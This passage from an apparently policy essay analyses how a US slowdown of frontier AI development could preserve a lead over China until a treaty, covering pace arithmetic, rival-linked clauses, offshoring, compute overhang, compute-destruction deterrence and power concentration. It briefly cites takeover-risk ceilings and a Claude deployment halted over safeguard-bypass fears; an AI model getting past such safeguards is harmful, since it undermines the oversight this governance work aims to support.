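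Each month of delay uses up two-thirds of a month of lead, whatever the pace, so the government could divide the slowdown differently. It could, for example, let companies run at full speed for nine months and then halt them for nine, which would also gain nine months of delay and leave a two-month lead. The delay would then come when models are more capable, which is when AI Futures Project wants it. But this would leave less time for a late treaty, because the remaining two months of lead would last only three months under a halt, compared with six at half pace.

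The government would also need a law that slows progress to half pace. Kokotajlo guesses that American companies use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. He would make them use 80% to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and training, and his off-the-cuff estimate is that this might slow progress by 25–50%. If that is right, half pace is at the top of the range, and a government that needed it might have to allow less than 20% for research and training.

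Each of the assumptions could be wrong. If the lead is four months, China catches up after American companies have spent 12 months at half pace, six months before the treaty. If Chinese developers could maintain full speed without American models to copy, an eight-month lead would last 16 months at half pace, which is also too short. If the treaty takes 30 months, American companies would have to run at 70% of full speed to keep a two-month lead. A government that planned for a four-month lead and wanted to keep one month of it could slow its companies only to three-quarters pace, which would delay development by four and a half months before the treaty.

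The treaty delays AI development far more than the national rule that precedes it. If both countries work at quarter pace for four years under the treaty, they gain three years of delay and the two-month lead stays the same. The main purpose of the national rule in this design is to reach the treaty with some lead left. A government that used up its whole lead in the first 12 months would get more delay at the start, but would have no lead to fall back on if the treaty failed.

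China could also exploit the design by prolonging the talks. While the United States works at half pace, China gains a third of a month on it each month, and would catch up after 24 months without having signed anything. The American rule therefore needs a set date for changing the pace. After 12 months, the lead would be down to four months. If the talks have made no progress by then, the government could raise the pace to three-quarters, which would halve China's monthly gain and make the remaining lead last another 24 months.

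### Tying the rule to what the rival does

A fixed date addresses only stalling. AI Futures Project would also tighten the national risk ceiling if China introduces similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. In the worked design, such a clause could keep the American pace below the Chinese pace by a third of full speed. If testers found that China had sped up by a tenth of full speed, American companies could speed up by the same amount. If China slowed down, the American rule would tighten automatically, so China would have something to gain from restraint even before a treaty.

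The same clause could set off a new race. Suppose testers overestimate China's pace by *e* and don't notice the error. The United States speeds up by *e*, and for each unit of American acceleration, China speeds up by *k*. The clause then requires the United States to speed up again. If *k* is below 1, the total American increase approaches

*e*/(1 − *k*).

In the worked design, *k* is one-third because China copies part of any American progress. An error of a tenth of full speed raises the American pace from 0.5 to 0.65. But if China has a similar clause and *k* is 0.8, the same error eventually raises the pace to 1, or full speed, ending American restraint even though nobody broke a promise. If *k* is 1, even a tiny uncorrected error eventually has the same result.

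An automatic clause that relied on headlines could easily lead to such an error. The July headlines about Kimi K3, for example, would have loosened the American rule.

Responding by only half as much makes the clause more stable. The American increase is then 0.5*e*/(1 − 0.5*k*), so even if *k* is 1, an error of a tenth leads to an increase of only a tenth. However, a weaker response loses some of the lead when China does speed up. If China sped up by a tenth of full speed at the start of the 18 months, the United States would have about 0.9 months of lead left instead of two. The government could reduce both dangers by requiring two independent tests before it loosens the rule, and by limiting how much the pace can rise in any quarter. It could tighten the rule on weaker evidence, because slowing down by mistake for a few months loses little of the lead and doesn't alarm China.

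Changing the pace in small steps that both sides know in advance also makes overreaction less likely. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes this for companies, including Chinese ones. Each company would delay its next frontier release by two weeks, the one after that by four, and so on up to a ceiling such as 12 weeks. If an outsider raced ahead, the companies could shorten the delays. The essay compares this with New START, the nuclear treaty that gave the United States and Russia seven years to reach its central limits.

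For a company that would otherwise release a frontier model every 13 weeks, the six steps would add 42 weeks of delay over about two years and four months. Only six of those weeks would come from the first two releases. The scheme therefore carries little risk at first, when trust is lowest, but it also gains little time if danger is close. A breach would be easy to see because anyone can check release dates. But a company could keep to every date while training ever stronger models for internal use, so a version for states would need to cover training runs.

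### Development moves to laxer countries

If a national rule covers only what companies do in the United States, one of them could train its models abroad. After 18 months at full speed, it would be nine months of progress ahead of the companies that stayed and worked at half pace. Chinese developers could then copy the unrestrained company's work. If this let China run at full speed again, the companies that stayed would lose their eight-month lead over China in 16 months instead of 24.

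Governments may be able to tell that a company is moving AI development abroad to avoid limits when it leases large amounts of training capacity there, relocates its senior researchers, or seeks to export far more chips than its foreign customers need. The remedy is to apply the limits to the company and its chips wherever they are. The United States already requires a licence to export advanced chips to certain data centres abroad. It could make these licences conditional on the data centres' owners following the limits that apply at home. Allied countries could also close their markets to models trained outside the rules. Neither measure would restrain a country with its own supply of chips, though few countries have one for now.

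### The overhang comes loose

Even a mild slowdown builds up an overhang. If the stock of AI chips doubles each year, American companies will have about 2.8 times as many chips after 18 months of AI development at half pace. "Full speed" would then be faster than it was when the government calculated the lead. In a longer example from Kokotajlo, developers who are a year away from superintelligence in 2029 agree to hold back, but their deal collapses in 2033. By then, with more compute and several years of research, they might be only a month away.

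When a limit on AI training ends, the danger of a sudden jump in capabilities is greater if chips for serving customers have accumulated much faster than anyone was allowed to use them for training, or if companies have stockpiled training data and untested algorithms. A national regulator can limit the jump by raising the training allowance gradually. Between states, the main proposal is mutually assured compute destruction. Plan A's bluntest version would put new American data centres in a country such as Mongolia and new Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, where each country's rival could seize them without attacking its homeland.

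Tom Davidson, another researcher, doubts that this threat would deter a violation. If America destroyed China's new chips, China would destroy America's, and both economies would depend more on those chips the longer the deal had lasted. China might therefore bet that America wouldn't carry out the threat. Kokotajlo replies that the damage should be severe, so that governments use the option only to stop something worse. His reply is persuasive if a country openly rushes to build superintelligence, but much less so for a series of small violations, none of which would justify wrecking the economy. An agreement therefore also needs milder penalties.

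### Power gathers in one project or state

A regulator that can only approve or refuse other people's projects has limited power over AI. Carlsmith worries more about restraint that merges development into a single national or international project, or that relies on one state's military dominance. At the international level, no neutral party can judge a project's safety, so whoever judges it may also end up controlling the AI.

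A ceiling on total risk is also easier to meet with fewer companies. In the earlier example of a ceiling on takeover risk, three companies working for 30 months could each run a risk of only 0.57% a month if the total was to stay at 40%, while a single company could run 1.7% a month. A regulator that looked only at the total risk would want the companies to merge, although the merged company might gain enormous power.

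Governments and voters should be suspicious when only one developer still holds a licence, when the body that judges models starts building its own, or when a president keeps renewing emergency powers. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and making powers expire unless legislators renew them. Kokotajlo would give the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions about AI. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would check the results.

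Some of these safeguards make other failures more likely. If companies know when a limit expires, they can stockpile chips and data for the day after. An expiry date on the regulator's emergency powers is therefore safer than one on the limit itself.

### Alarm becomes a national-security race

A serious accident could persuade governments to slow down, or to try to control the technology before their enemies do. Kokotajlo is encouraged by how quickly alarm can change policy. He says the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, ordered a halt to a deployment of Claude over fears that users could bypass its safeguards. But a government that can change course that fast could decide just as quickly to build a secret project.

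In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted international control of atomic energy. But under the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. They never agreed, and an arms race followed. Each government feared what the other would do in the meantime, so their shared fear of the technology wasn't enough to produce an agreement.

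Officials who describe every AI accident as proof of a foreign threat, or start classifying safety research, may be moving towards such a race. Legislators who exempt military projects from a limit on companies may be doing the same, so a national rule should cover the government's own projects. The United States and China could also use their incident channel to agree in advance on who will investigate an accident and what they will publish. An investigation that both sides accept would make it harder to blame the rival for a fault in the AI.

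### A new government undoes one layer

Restraint planned over several years has to survive elections. If the worked design started in July 2027, the treaty would take effect in January 2029, the month the next American president takes office. The new president might refuse to sign, or repeal the national rule and keep the treaty. American participation in the Paris climate agreement has changed with the presidency several times.

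Measures that depend on one person's signature are the weak points, especially when a leading candidate promises to cancel them. Congress can put the national rule into a statute, which is harder to undo than an executive order. Negotiators can bring senators from both parties into the talks early and try to finish well before an election. In the worked design, starting in January 2027 would have given them a six-month margin, but that is no longer realistic given the state of the bills in Congress.

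Each level should also be able to work for a while without the others. If the new president abandons the treaty when the American lead is two months, a national rule that doesn't lapse with the treaty can still hold development to half pace for six months, which gives the parties some time to repair the agreement. If the president repeals the national rule instead, individual companies could keep their own limits, and embedded evaluators could stay and tell China whether American developers had sped up. These weaker measures would hold only briefly, but they could give the two governments time to talk before a policy change in one country starts a race between them.
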